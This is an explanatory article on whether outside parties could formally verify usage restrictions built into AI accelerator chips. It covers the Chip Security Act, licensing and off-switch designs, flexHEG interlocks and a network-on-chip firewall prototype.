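# Formal verification of hardware access control and the outside checking of on-chip governance for AI accelerators

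## Usage restrictions on AI chips and what an outside party would have to check

On-chip governance means using functions built into AI chips to report, verify or limit how people use those chips. Functions that limit use enforce usage restrictions, which are rules on what a chip may do, for whom, where or how much. The United States already attaches such rules to exports of its most capable AI chips, but it enforces them mainly through licences, paperwork and investigations. If the chip itself enforces a rule, the company that designed it can say that the rule holds, but a regulator or a foreign buyer has no obvious way to check. Chip engineers can use a technique called formal verification to establish that a circuit obeys a rule, and researchers have applied it to the small firewalls inside chips that control which component can reach which. Whether an outsider could use it to confirm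 a restriction on an AI chip depends largely on how chips work and how companies make them.

### Requests, gates and registers

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which mostly consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best-known kind. Such a chip is a system-on-chip, which combines the arithmetic units with memory controllers, links to the host computer and other accelerators, and several small processors that manage start-up, power and security. The company that sells the chip may not have designed all of it, since chip companies commonly license some parts from other firms as IP blocks, which are reusable components of a chip design.

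The components communicate by sending read and write requests over the network-on-chip, the web of connections between them. Each request carries an address, a label identifying its sender and, for a write, the data. Some addresses lead to memory and others to control registers, small storage cells whose contents set how a component behaves. A write to one register may change a clock speed, and a write to another may open a debugging port that exposes much of the rest of the chip. Whether a chip enforces a rule therefore depends in large part on which senders can write to which registers.

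Access-control logic is circuitry in the path of the requests that compares each sender's label and the requested address with a list of permitted combinations, then passes or blocks the request. Unlike the circuitry, the list can usually be changed. Firmware, the low-level software that runs when the chip starts, loads the list into the access-control logic's own control registers, and the values stored there are the configuration. Two chips with identical circuits can therefore behave differently, with one blocking access to a register that the other leaves open, and nobody could tell them apart by studying the circuits alone.

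Engineers write a digital chip as source code, in a language such as Verilog, at a level of detail called register-transfer level (RTL). Software translates the RTL into a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Other software then places the gates and routes the wires to produce the circuit layout, a geometric pattern for every layer of the chip. A factory, often owned by a different company from the one that wrote the RTL, prints those patterns in silicon. The RTL is the form of the design that a person or a proof tool can best analyze, but companies guard it as a trade secret. An outsider can buy only the finished chip, which has tens of billions of transistors. Between the RTL and the finished chip, somebody could insert a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the chip.

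### What a proof covers

A very small circuit can show how formal verification works. Suppose a chip has one block of memory and two processors, A and B, that send requests to it through a gate. The gate stores a single bit, L. It blocks all reads from B while L is 1 and allows them while L is 0. Only A can write to L, and a reset sets L to 1. An engineer wants to prove that no read from B ever reaches the memory. A precise statement like this about a design's behaviour is called a property.

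Ordinary testing runs the design on a selection of inputs, while formal verification uses a mathematical model of the design to cover every possible sequence of inputs. Here the tool soon finds a sequence that breaks the property (a counterexample), in which A writes 0 to L in one clock cycle and B reads in the next. Whether that is a bug depends on what A is for. If A runs firmware that never unlocks the gate, the engineer can add that as an assumption, which rules out the counterexample. The result is then that B cannot get through as long as A never unlocks the gate, and someone still has to check A's firmware by other means.

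The simplest kind of search covers a fixed number of cycles. For example, the design might also include a timer, T, that starts at 0, adds 1 every cycle and sets L to 0 when it reads 1,000. The designers might have added it for debugging and forgotten to remove it. A search of the first 100 cycles would correctly find nothing wrong in them, but it would miss the gate opening after about 1,000 cycles, which take about a millionth of a second on a chip running at a billion cycles per second.

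A proof that covers any number of cycles uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. For the version without the timer, the invariant can be "L is 1". It holds after a reset, and if it holds in one cycle it holds in the next, because only A could change L and the assumption rules that out. As long as L is 1, the gate blocks B. By mathematical induction, these checks prove that B stays blocked in a run of any length.

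With the timer restored, the step from one cycle to the next fails, because a state with L at 1 and T at 1,000 leads to a state with L at 0. The tool can find this without counting up to 1,000. But the same check can fail when nothing is wrong. If T wraps round to 0 after 511, it never reaches 1,000 and the gate stays shut for good, but the invariant "L is 1" is too weak to prove this because it doesn't limit T. The engineer has to strengthen the invariant to "L is 1 and T is at most 511", which every step preserves. On a real design, finding the right strengthening can take up much of the work. A circuit with *n* bits of storage also has 2ⁿ conceivable states, so engineers tend to prove things about one block at a time and make assumptions about its neighbours. Anyone who later relies on such a proof also relies on those assumptions.

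### Who would want to check

The case for building restrictions into chips starts with smuggling. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, calls it "indisputable" that people divert AI chips to countries where US rules forbid them, including China, though nobody knows the volume. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). An export licence binds the parties to a sale but does much less to constrain whoever has the chip two resales later. Partly for this reason, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who worked as a particle physicist and has designed chips, has argued for enforcement in the hardware. His talk *Regulation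 of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025) proposed time-limited licences and circuitry that proves where a chip is. Researchers have sketched more ambitious designs, some of which would restrict the computations a chip may perform.

A regulator, in the American case the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), worries mainly about the chip's owner, who has physical possession of the chip, perhaps for years, and may have good commercial reasons to want the restriction to fail. A foreign buyer worries instead that the maker or its government has kept some undocumented control over the chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) relayed a statement by China's cyber regulator that it had met Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the company's H20 chips. The regulator cited American experts as revealing that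 Nvidia's chips could track location and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied having any backdoor. Some American lawmakers want the chips to have location tracking.

The two worries require different evidence. The regulator wants to know that a stated rule holds whatever the owner does. The buyer wants to know that the chip enforces the stated rule and nothing else, which is harder to establish because a proof about one gate does not cover a second, undocumented path around it. A cloud company that rents out accelerators may accept a restriction but still want assurance that it will not halt lawful work. An independent laboratory has no stake in the rule, but both sides have to trust it, and it needs access that the maker may not wish to give. CSET recommends this kind of intermediary for location checks, with a third party certified by BIS running the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

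### The Chip Security Act

The United States has no law that requires a chip to enforce a usage restriction, but Congress is close to passing a related requirement. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with seven cosponsors, including Foster, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the committee's version would cost the federal government, not counting industry's costs, about $12 million through 2031, subject to appropriation.

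The committee's text of the Chip Security Act defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require some mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted covered chips sent abroad, using techniques already feasible on the day the act becomes law. Periodic audits at the buyer's site count, so the department could meet this requirement without any change to a chip. Within the same year, it would also have to issue a rule on reporting chips that fail the check, including cases with evidence of tampering. Any stronger requirement would have to wait for an assessment due two years after enactment, and the department may then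 take up to two more years to impose what it finds appropriate. The original bill gave 180 days for the basic requirement. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, attributes the delay to industry pressure and also makes the fair objection that inspectors who come on a predictable schedule give a smuggler time to move the chips.

The strictest option in the bill requires a chip to signal its location when it comes online. The version CSET favours uses "landmark" servers at known places. A server sends the chip a challenge, the chip answers using a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer within 10 milliseconds means the responding chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays can only loosen this bound.

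In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster gave a different account in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). He said Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing" but responded "yeah, of course we can do this" when technical safeguards came up. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The evidence is therefore Foster's memory of unrecorded conversations, and he is a cosponsor of the bill.

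Independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with Foster that the technology for tracking chips after sale is readily available, and that much of it is already in Nvidia's products. CSET compared the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concluded that pings backed by physical inspections could work at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", producing leads for investigators and making smuggling more expensive. Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, and said on 30 November 2026 that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It is now hard to argue that tracking in general is infeasible, though the objection that it is untested has held up better. CSET thinks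 the shortcomings of location checks have had too little attention, and it wants a trial period in which companies choose their own method before BIS mandates one.

By July 2026 lawmakers were moving to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's objection. The measures gained momentum in November after revelations of an affair between Huang and a former executive of another company, whom US officials have accused of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and Huang denies sharing sensitive information. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave what Faisal describes as the last approval the three measures needed.

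A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. The bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and a House vote was expected as early as that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). It would also make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips, which would restrict who may use a chip regardless of its location. The tracking provisions may differ in detail from the committee's March wording.

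None of this requires anyone to prove that a chip's access control works. In a location check, an outside server can measure roughly where a chip was when it responded, without much knowledge of its circuits, although the check does rely on the chip to keep its secret key from leaking, which is partly a job for access control. A usage restriction has to hold at all times and for every request, including requests that were never tested. Foster has treated the two separately from early on. He told Reuters that he wanted rules for tracking chips and separate rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting. The Chip Security Act addresses tracking. Foster told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a stricter bill, under which advanced GPUs would need an operating licence, verified before the chip could connect. If Congress passes something like that, whether the access control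 works will be a legal question as well as an engineering one.

### Five links

An outside party would have to confirm five things to answer that question for a particular chip. If any one of them fails, the other four are not enough.

1. The property expresses the rule. Lawyers write rules about companies, countries and amounts of computing, while engineers write properties about senders, addresses and registers, and somebody has to translate. In the small example above, a flawless proof that B never reads the memory is no help if the rule was meant to stop B from writing to it.

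2. The design satisfies the property. This is the part that formal verification addresses directly. The outsider needs either the RTL or a reason to believe someone who has seen it, and also needs to know the assumptions and whether the proof covers 100 cycles or all of them.

3. The configuration is right. The gate in the example protects nothing once L is 0. A chip can report its own settings in a signed statement, called an attestation, but then the outsider has to trust whatever does the signing.

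4. The chip matches the design. The proof concerns a model of the RTL, and between the RTL and the silicon lie several rounds of translation by software and a factory that may be on another continent.

5. Nobody has altered the chip in use. A laboratory might examine a sample on the day it leaves the factory, but the chip that worries a regulator has since spent two years in somebody else's data centre.

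## Stating a usage restriction as a property of the hardware

The first of the five links, translating the rule into a property, is easy for a firewall between a chip's components. The senders, the addresses and the list of permitted combinations all exist on the chip as wires and registers, so an engineer can refer to them directly in the property.

Usage restrictions are rarely written as properties of hardware. A chip has no signal that records its owner's nationality or what someone intends to do with its output. Someone has to choose things the chip can observe, such as a digital signature, a count of clock cycles or the delay before a reply arrives, and argue that a rule about them enforces the policy. A proof can show that the chip follows a rule about the signature or the count, but it doesn't show that the rule enforces the policy, so an outside party has to judge that argument separately.

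Three published designs are detailed enough to show what a proof would have to cover. They are not fully independent, because James Petrie, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, wrote two of them and co-wrote the third.

### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip does no useful work unless it holds a current digital licence from a regulator. The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can get the licence by email and load it by hand. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security and the RAND Corporation proposed the idea in January 2024. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) then described a minimal version that existing chips could receive as a firmware update. Of the three designs, offline licensing comes closest to the operating licence in the bill that Foster plans to introduce.

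The licence is a small file that contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key in its firmware. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, enough to run a chip at a billion cycles per second for about eleven and a half days.

When the chip starts up or uses up its last licence, the firmware looks for a new one and makes four checks. The identity number in the licence must match the chip's, the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used, the allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for instance) and the signature must be valid. If the licence passes, the firmware permanently records its number, so nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches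 zero, the chip halts until it gets another licence.

The four checks compare stored values, which a proof can address. But they protect nothing if another component can write to the meter or to the record of used licences, so somebody would also have to prove which senders can reach those registers, as in ordinary access control. The chip must also run only firmware that its maker has signed, and it must reject older signed versions that lack the licence check. Petrie infers from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100, one of its data-centre GPUs, already has both protections. He could not tell how much tamper-resistant memory the H100 has left for recording used licences. If it has room for only tens or hundreds of entries, each licence would have to cover a longer period of use.

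A proof could show that the chip accepts only licences with a valid signature, but not that only the regulator can produce one. An outside party would have to assume that the mathematics of the signature scheme prevents forgery and that the regulator keeps its key secret.

Petrie also leaves open how the chip halts, and says that the right protection for this step depends on the implementation. This is a large gap for anyone writing a property, because "halts" has to become a statement about which circuits stop. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that an unlicensed chip might shut down completely, lose a single function such as memory transfers, or only slow down. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that RAND's version would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its performance. Proving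 that a chip does nothing is different from proving that it runs a hundred times more slowly, and a regulator would need to know which had been proved.

Counting clock cycles makes the translation easier. Petrie picked them because they closely track the time a chip spends running, every AI chip can count them, and the aim was only to switch chips on or off. The firmware doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another, whereas Nvidia's 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining did. The drawback is that the same licence would cover a weather forecast or a prohibited training run. O'Gara and colleagues list alternatives that reveal more about the work, including uses of the arithmetic units, memory transfers and traffic between chips. Modern GPUs already track many of these, but a rule based on them would also need an argument about which kinds of work produce which readings.

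### Thousands of off-switches

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the licence check from the firmware into the circuitry and repeats it thousands of times across the chip. Each copy, which he calls a security block, controls a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. The repetition protects against attackers who have the chip and laboratory equipment, because they would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control. The blocks are off by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

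To get a licence, a block generates a random number that it uses only once. The chip's owner passes the number to the authorising body, which returns a licence valid for that number alone. The block then adds to its stored usage allowance, for which Petrie gives four rules:

1. It starts at zero when the chip powers on.
2. It rises by a specified amount when a valid licence arrives.
3. It falls by one with each authorised operation.
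4. At zero, the block halts the essential logic it controls.

These rules are closer to hardware properties than anything else in the three designs. Each concerns one stored number and a few events, although an engineer would still have to specify what the English leaves implicit, such as whether anything else may raise the allowance. Petrie estimates that each block would need about 40,000 transistors, against 80 billion in an H100, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of the chip. Verification tools work far better on a circuit the size of a single block than on a whole accelerator. Because Petrie's design treats everything outside the block as untrusted, a proof would also need few assumptions about the surrounding circuitry. One proof about the block's RTL would cover every copy.

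The policy, however, is that an unlicensed chip should be useless, which also depends on where the blocks are. If any path through the chip avoids all the blocks, the chip can compute without a licence even when every block obeys its four rules. Petrie proposes auditing the physical layout to confirm that every path for computation and data passes through several blocks. This audit would have to cover the entire accelerator and would require the layout, which is among the maker's most closely guarded secrets. He does not describe how the audit would work, and it would probably be harder than proving properties of the blocks.

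A smaller difficulty, which Petrie concedes, is that it can be hard to verify that a random number generator works properly. He sketches an alternative block that uses a stored counter, and others that use different kinds of cryptography or none. He suggests putting several kinds of block on each chip so that a flaw in one would not unlock the whole chip. This is sensible security engineering, but each kind would need its own proof.

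Ansari doubts that the blocks would stay as small as Petrie estimates. Judging by published figures for securing smartcards and payment terminals, 40,000 transistors looks barely enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage supply.

Petrie also addresses the foreign buyer's worry, and wants to make sure that nobody can use the blocks to stop lawful work, leak data or tamper with results. The four rules for the allowance cover none of this, so a buyer would need proofs of further properties. Petrie accepts that outsiders' trust would depend on a detailed investigation of the design, the manufacturing and how the keys get onto the chip.

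### The guarantee processor and the interlock

The third and most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each accelerator, or small group of accelerators, a small "guarantee processor" that checks whether their use complies with agreed rules. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround the processor and the accelerators it checks. A flexHEG could report what the accelerators have done or block anything against the rules, and the parties to an agreement could change the rules later with a software update.

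A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), describes how the guarantee processor could control the accelerator through an "interlock", a component on the accelerator's data path. In the full version, all data and instructions entering the accelerator pass through the interlock, so the guarantee processor can inspect and stop them. Someone checking the design would want to know that there is no other path into the accelerator, that the rule-checking software is correct, and that only the right parties can change that software.

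The last of these is access control, and Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for it. The guarantee processor accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it, such as five out of seven governments. The code skips duplicate signatures and any from parties not on the list, and accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid ones. A few dozen lines like these are a realistic target for a proof.

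An approved update can change the list of parties, the number of signatures or the approval procedure itself, so a proof about the current software applies only until the next update. David Dalrymple, who conceived the original flexHEG, wanted the rules to limit what future rules could say, for instance so that no update could ever make chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues think this is most likely infeasible for early versions. Developers would first have to invent a formal language for rules and define "backdoor" and "phoning home" precisely in it. They would then need permanent firmware to enforce those definitions, and it would have to be right the first time because nobody could update it.

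The most detailed flexHEG example is a limit on the computation used to train a model. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is an arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that AI models use. Regulators treat the total as a rough proxy for a model's capabilities. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The total is hard to count because a large training run uses thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results.

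In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each interlock starts its own count at zero after someone power-cycles the accelerator to clear its memory. The interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it holds. When the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches the whole log. The receiving interlock adds entries for any accelerators missing from its own log and keeps the higher count where both logs list the same accelerator. The sum of the entries is the amount of computation that could have contributed to the result.

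The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each kept a single total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log instead lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange.

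This bookkeeping is definite enough to state as a property, but it depends on numbers that may be wrong. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock has an accurate count of the operations its own accelerator has performed, and suggest that it could get this count by reading the accelerator's performance counters, scanning the code or estimating from power consumption. If the initial count is wrong, the error will spread through the whole cluster even if the bookkeeping is perfect. Ansari considers existing performance counters the weakest option against a determined owner, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

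The interlock also has to account for data from outside the cluster, which could contain the results of earlier computation disguised as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne propose either having an auditor vouch for outside data or delaying its use. They estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month delay, someone trying to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in stages would need at least 30 months. If an auditor vouches for the data instead, the computation limit depends partly on a person's judgment about where the data came from.

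### Which restrictions reduce to access control

The other restrictions in this literature divide in the same way. Petrie and colleagues sketch in an appendix what flexHEGs might enforce, and O'Gara and colleagues cover licences, location and cluster size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds the approval of individual workloads. The table sorts the main proposals by what they would require besides access control.

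| Restriction | Type | What the chip would decide | What else the rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several parties must approve any change to the rules | Mostly access control | Whether enough of them signed the update | Safe custody of the signing keys |
| The chip runs only with a current licence | Mostly access control | Whether the licence is valid and the essential circuits may run | A reliable meter, and an authority to decide who gets a licence |
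| Only approved workloads run | Mostly access control | Whether an approver signed this workload | An approver who understands the workload |
| The chip exchanges data only with authorised chips | Mostly access control | Whether the other chip's identity is acceptable | Knowledge of the cluster as a whole |
| The chip works only in permitted places | Access control and measurement | Whether to run after a location check | Response times and trustworthy landmark servers |
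| One model may use only so much computation | Access control and measurement | Whether to block further work | A true count on every accelerator, and an account of outside data |
| Certain training methods are off limits | Access control and measurement | Whether to block the work | A reliable way to recognise the method |
| Nobody uses the chip for malicious purposes | Judgement about purpose | Nothing that it can observe | A person's view of the user's intent |

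Even in the upper rows, the hardware property can leave out part of the restriction. O'Gara and colleagues describe a cap on cluster size in which each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identities of the chips it communicates with and limits their number. Only a trusted body can change the limit. An engineer could try to prove that one chip obeys its limit, but the policy is that nobody should assemble a cluster above a certain size. Network cards and switches generally have information only about the devices directly connected to them, so every chip might obey its own limit while the whole cluster exceeded the size the policy allows.

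Restrictions on training methods have a different weakness, which is that they rely on software to recognise the training. Software that does this from power use, network traffic and similar signs has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it on users who disguise their work. A proof could establish that the chip blocks everything the software flags, but experiments would still have to measure the software's accuracy.

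A better meter would not help with the last row. Petrie and colleagues, who propose the technology, give the example of someone who uses an AI model to look for security holes in a computer system. The computation may be the same whether the person intends to repair the holes or exploit them, and the chip has no information about that intent. Petrie and colleagues also think many safety properties of advanced models cannot yet be defined precisely enough for a chip to check them automatically. This rules out a large share of what policymakers might want from the technology.

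They get around this by leaving the judgement to people. An authority could audit a developer and then issue a licence, and the chip would only have to check the signature. Scher and Thiergart describe a finer-grained version, workload approval, in which a verifier approves each job in advance. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as medium and estimate two to five years, but warn that the verifier may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms. Licensing and workload approval look simple as hardware properties because somebody outside the chip has already made the difficult judgement. A proof could show that an unlicensed chip stops, but not that the authority was right to grant or refuse the licence. An authority that licenses all use of a chip can also effectively switch it off remotely.

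### A small block or the whole accelerator

A regulator is unlikely to get the complete source code of a leading accelerator, and proving anything about all of it would be a huge undertaking. Petrie and Aarne argue for checking the rules in a separate processor instead. This processor could be smaller and simpler than the accelerator, it would be under less pressure to run fast, and its designers could publish its design without revealing the accelerator maker's trade secrets. With the interlock in place, an outside party could treat the accelerator as a black box. This shrinks the trusted computing base, which is everything that has to work correctly for the claim to hold.

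I find no fault in that argument as far as it goes, but the guarantee processor can only judge what it can see.

The closer the interlock sits to the accelerator, the more data passes through it and the faster it has to be. Each second, an H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes with its memory, 900 gigabytes with neighbouring accelerators and 128 gigabytes over the link towards the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that just encrypting this traffic would take about 11% of the chip's computing power for the memory, 3% for the neighbouring accelerators and 0.5% for the network link.

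For a project without the accelerator maker's help, they favour the slow end, where the interlock would be part of the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre. Other companies can already supply replacement controllers. The interlock could monitor data moving between machines from there, but it would have to read the accelerator's memory separately to monitor what happens inside. The guarantee processor would check the calculations by repeating a random sample of them. They would like it to have roughly 1/192 of the computing power of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for this task. Random checks can make cheating risky, but they provide statistical evidence rather than proof.

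Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator would give it better access and make it harder to tamper with. Petrie and Aarne concede that this requires significant help from the manufacturer, as does a firmware version, because the chip runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. They guess that adding the hardware to all leading designs would take 1 to 4 years. Drawing on an analysis of Nvidia's sales by the research institute Epoch AI, they allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work.

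In April 2025, they aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027. By their estimates, a manufacturer that started in December 2026 would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Add-on hardware or firmware might take 2 to 4 years if it proved easy to integrate, which they describe as the main uncertainty.

### How ready the designs are

Ansari reviewed the literature up to April 2026 and rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. Ansari rated on-chip metering, flexHEG claims, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without working prototypes. Requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically is rated speculative, and location checks that rely on software and response times are rated near-term. The ratings are based on public documents, so they would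 miss anything a chip company has built privately. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

Petrie was more optimistic in 2024, when he thought firmware-based licensing could reach existing chips within a year. The two views do not directly contradict each other, because his estimate was for a minimal version that he knew was vulnerable to physical attack, whereas Ansari asks whether a mechanism is good enough for governance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends pursuing offline licensing in parallel, partly to reduce risk sooner.

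Treaty proposals do not rely entirely on restrictions built into the chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which three include firmware-based offline licensing, four include kill switches, and seven include on-site inspectors. The paper argues that an agreement that gathers chips into monitored buildings can always resort to cutting the power, and that on-chip mechanisms mainly make this drastic step less necessary. That seems right for chips in a known building, but cutting a building's power does not help with smuggled chips, which started the American debate and are where a restriction inside the chip would matter most.

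No known public work formally verifies a usage restriction on a commercial AI accelerator. The closest example in these papers is a passing remark by Petrie and Aarne that security logic on the small control processors inside Nvidia's GPUs "appears to be formally verified", but this concerns the chip's general security, not a limit on its use. O'Gara and colleagues think formal verification could provide strong evidence for mechanisms of this kind. They also think proving every component correct in all relevant circumstances is probably infeasible, so they suggest concentrating on the most security-critical components. In all three designs, those include the logic that determines who can change a meter, a record of used licences or a list of authorised signers.

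## Testing a network-on-chip firewall against malformed commands

The logic that protects a meter or a record of used licences has to work even when another component on the chip sends it malformed requests. LeMay and Gunter (2015), in *Network-on-Chip Firewall*, studied this problem on a small scale. They designed a firewall for the connections inside a chip, built a prototype and searched a formal model of it for faults. The search found a fault that ordinary testing would probably have missed. They believed their work, first circulated in April 2014, was the first attempt to find vulnerabilities that arise when a component violates the protocol of the on-chip network.

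LeMay and Gunter designed their firewall with mobile phones in mind, since any of the IP blocks in a phone's main chip could be defective or malicious. Chips already have memory management units, which translate and restrict the addresses that software uses. But LeMay and Gunter objected that commercial processors come with no strong assurance that these units are correct, and that it is hard to check that they are all configured correctly. Their firewall puts the whole policy under the control of one small processor and keeps the circuits simple enough to analyze.

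### An interposer on every port

The components in the prototype communicate through AXI, a widely used protocol for on-chip connections. Arm's *AMBA AXI Protocol Specification* (2025) uses "manager" for a component that sends requests and "subordinate" for one that answers them. A processor is usually a manager, and a memory controller is a subordinate. LeMay and Gunter placed a small circuit, which they call an interposer, on each port where a manager sends requests into the network.

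Each interposer has a policy decision point, which stores rules and checks whether any of them allows a request. It also has two policy enforcement points, one for reads and one for writes, which pass or block the request. A rule consists of a base address, a region size and two bits that set whether the component may read and write there. The region size must be a power of two. An interposer starts with no rule that allows anything, so it blocks every request until it receives a policy.

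Only one processor on the chip, the "integrity core," can configure the interposers, and it does so over its own wires. It is very simple and has 16 kilobytes of memory that no other core can reach. Some earlier designs saved wiring by sending configuration commands over the main network, but an outside party would then need a proof that no other component could send such a command. With separate wires, the outside party can confirm this by checking what the wires connect.

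When no rule allows a request, the interposer holds it and sends the integrity core the request's address and type (read or write). The core's firmware may respond with a new rule. It then has the interposer check the request again. If there is still no match, the interposer drops the request and returns the error a component would get for addressing a missing device. The firmware holds the complete policy, while most interposers in the prototype hold only two rules and a few hold four. When an interposer is full, a new rule replaces the oldest.

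### One request and one rule

Suppose a chip has 256 addresses, numbered 0 to 255, and an interposer holds a single rule with base address 64, region size 16 and permission to read but not write. The rule covers addresses 64 to 79. Written as eight binary digits, 64 is 01000000, and the addresses in the region are those that start with 0100. To check whether a request's address is in the region, the circuit only has to compare the first four digits.

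A read of address 70 (01000110 in binary) matches the rule and goes through. A write to address 70 fails because the rule doesn't permit writing. A read of address 80 (01010000) fails because its first four digits are 0101. The sizes are powers of two so that the circuit can check an address by its leading digits, without working out whether one number is larger than another. It therefore needs little circuitry to compare a request with all its rules at once. If the network is ready, a permitted request passes through in the same clock cycle.

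The check covers only the address in the request, but a single AXI request can start a burst, a series of transfers to several addresses. A burst of eight one-byte reads starting at address 78 would continue to 85, six addresses past the end of the region. LeMay and Gunter leave it to the policy writer to make sure that a component is allowed to access every byte its permitted requests could reach.

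### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. It had two main processor cores, each running its own copy of Linux, plus the integrity core and a stand-in for a malicious GPU. Each main core had four ports and the GPU had one, so the system needed nine interposers.

LeMay and Gunter built two versions. In the first, each interposer has a direct link to the integrity core, and in the second, several interposers share a connection. The interposer source code is 518 lines in the first version and 512 in the second, and the firmware is 239 and 262 lines, excluding third-party libraries. An FPGA builds most of its logic from lookup tables, small memories that store the output for each combination of inputs, so their number is a rough measure of a circuit's size.

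| Design | Lookup tables | Increase over the reference design |
|---|---|---|
| Reference design without the firewall | 21,245 | |
| Integrity core added, no interposers | 22,297 | 5.0% |
| Complete firewall, shared connections | 26,282 | 23.7% |
| Complete firewall, direct links | 26,780 | 26.1% |

The interposers and their links account for most of the increase, at roughly 440 to 500 lookup tables per port. The number of lookup tables they use should grow with the number of ports, while one integrity core can serve many interposers. The percentages are high partly because the prototype's processors were tiny. The firewall would take up a much smaller share of a phone's chip, and the same should be true of a large accelerator.

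The firewall barely affected speed. In a session that included starting Linux, downloading files and compressing data, the interposers delayed six requests in total. The test was favourable because each copy of Linux needed only a few large regions of memory. A policy with many small regions would force the interposers to replace their rules often, and each replacement means waiting for the integrity core.

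With these rules in place, the two copies of Linux stayed separate without any supervising software on the main cores. Without restrictions, the stand-in GPU could respond to commands hidden in an image by writing a keystroke-logging program into Linux's memory. A firewall policy that confined the GPU to its own display memory blocked the attack.

The interposers inspect requests but not the data itself, so they do much less than the flexHEG interlock. They can control access to a meter but can't do the metering. LeMay and Gunter suggest, but did not build, an extension in which interposers could also measure how much traffic a component sends and block excessive amounts, which would bring them closer to enforcing a usage restriction.
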